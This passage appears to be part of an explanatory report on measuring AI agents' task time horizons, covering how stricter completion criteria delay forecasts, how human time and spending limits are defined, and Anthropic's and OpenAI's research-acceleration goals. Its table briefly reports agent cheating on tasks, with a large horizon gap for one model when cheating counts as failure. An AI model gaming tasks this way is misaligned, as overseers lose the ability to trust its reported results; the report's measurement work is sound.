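| Choice | Measured difference in the horizon | Later date under the stricter choice |
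|---|---|---|
| Maintainers decide instead of tests | About 6-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4- to 6-fold | 9 to 11 months |
| Cheating counts as failure instead of success | At least 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 20 months |
| Task length is a maintainer's time instead of an outsider's | 5- to 18-fold on METR's own code | 10 to 18 months |

These delays don't simply add up, because a rule against cheating, for instance, excludes some of the same work that maintainers would reject. Some criteria can't be converted into a delay, such as a requirement of 99% reliability, for which there is no measured trend. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

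The definition of human time should specify whether people could use AI. METR let its human experts use it on RE-Bench, whereas *WeirdML Time Horizons* assumes a typical AI researcher working without it. If people finish tasks faster with AI, the tasks count as shorter and the measured time horizon falls, though doubling times are probably affected less. Forecasts about very long tasks should also specify how much help the agent gets. None of METR's tasks include feedback from a manager, so, as Kwa points out, it isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project alone or would need the supervision a person gets.

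A spending limit belongs in the definition as well. Redwood Research's estimates assume that an agent may spend about as much as a person would cost for the same work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that individual AI researchers have run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Few companies would use an agent that can finish a task only at many times the human cost, even though it has the ability. Published horizons should also come with the underlying success rates. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading them alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks.

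Anthropic's safety threshold for accelerated AI research is based on the rate of progress in AI capabilities rather than on time horizons, so it doesn't specify a completion criterion. The version in effect since July 2026, which Cotra describes in her November post, requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. This avoids choosing a required horizon but leaves open how to measure progress. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but the company has said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

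OpenAI's published definition of its "research intern" goal, which is not a safety threshold, mentions tasks of a few days but gives no success rate and does not specify who decides whether a task is finished. Judging by their October results on four-to-eight-hour tasks, OpenAI's agents would probably miss a target of 50% unassisted success on tasks lasting several days. They might meet the target if it included tasks completed with human help.
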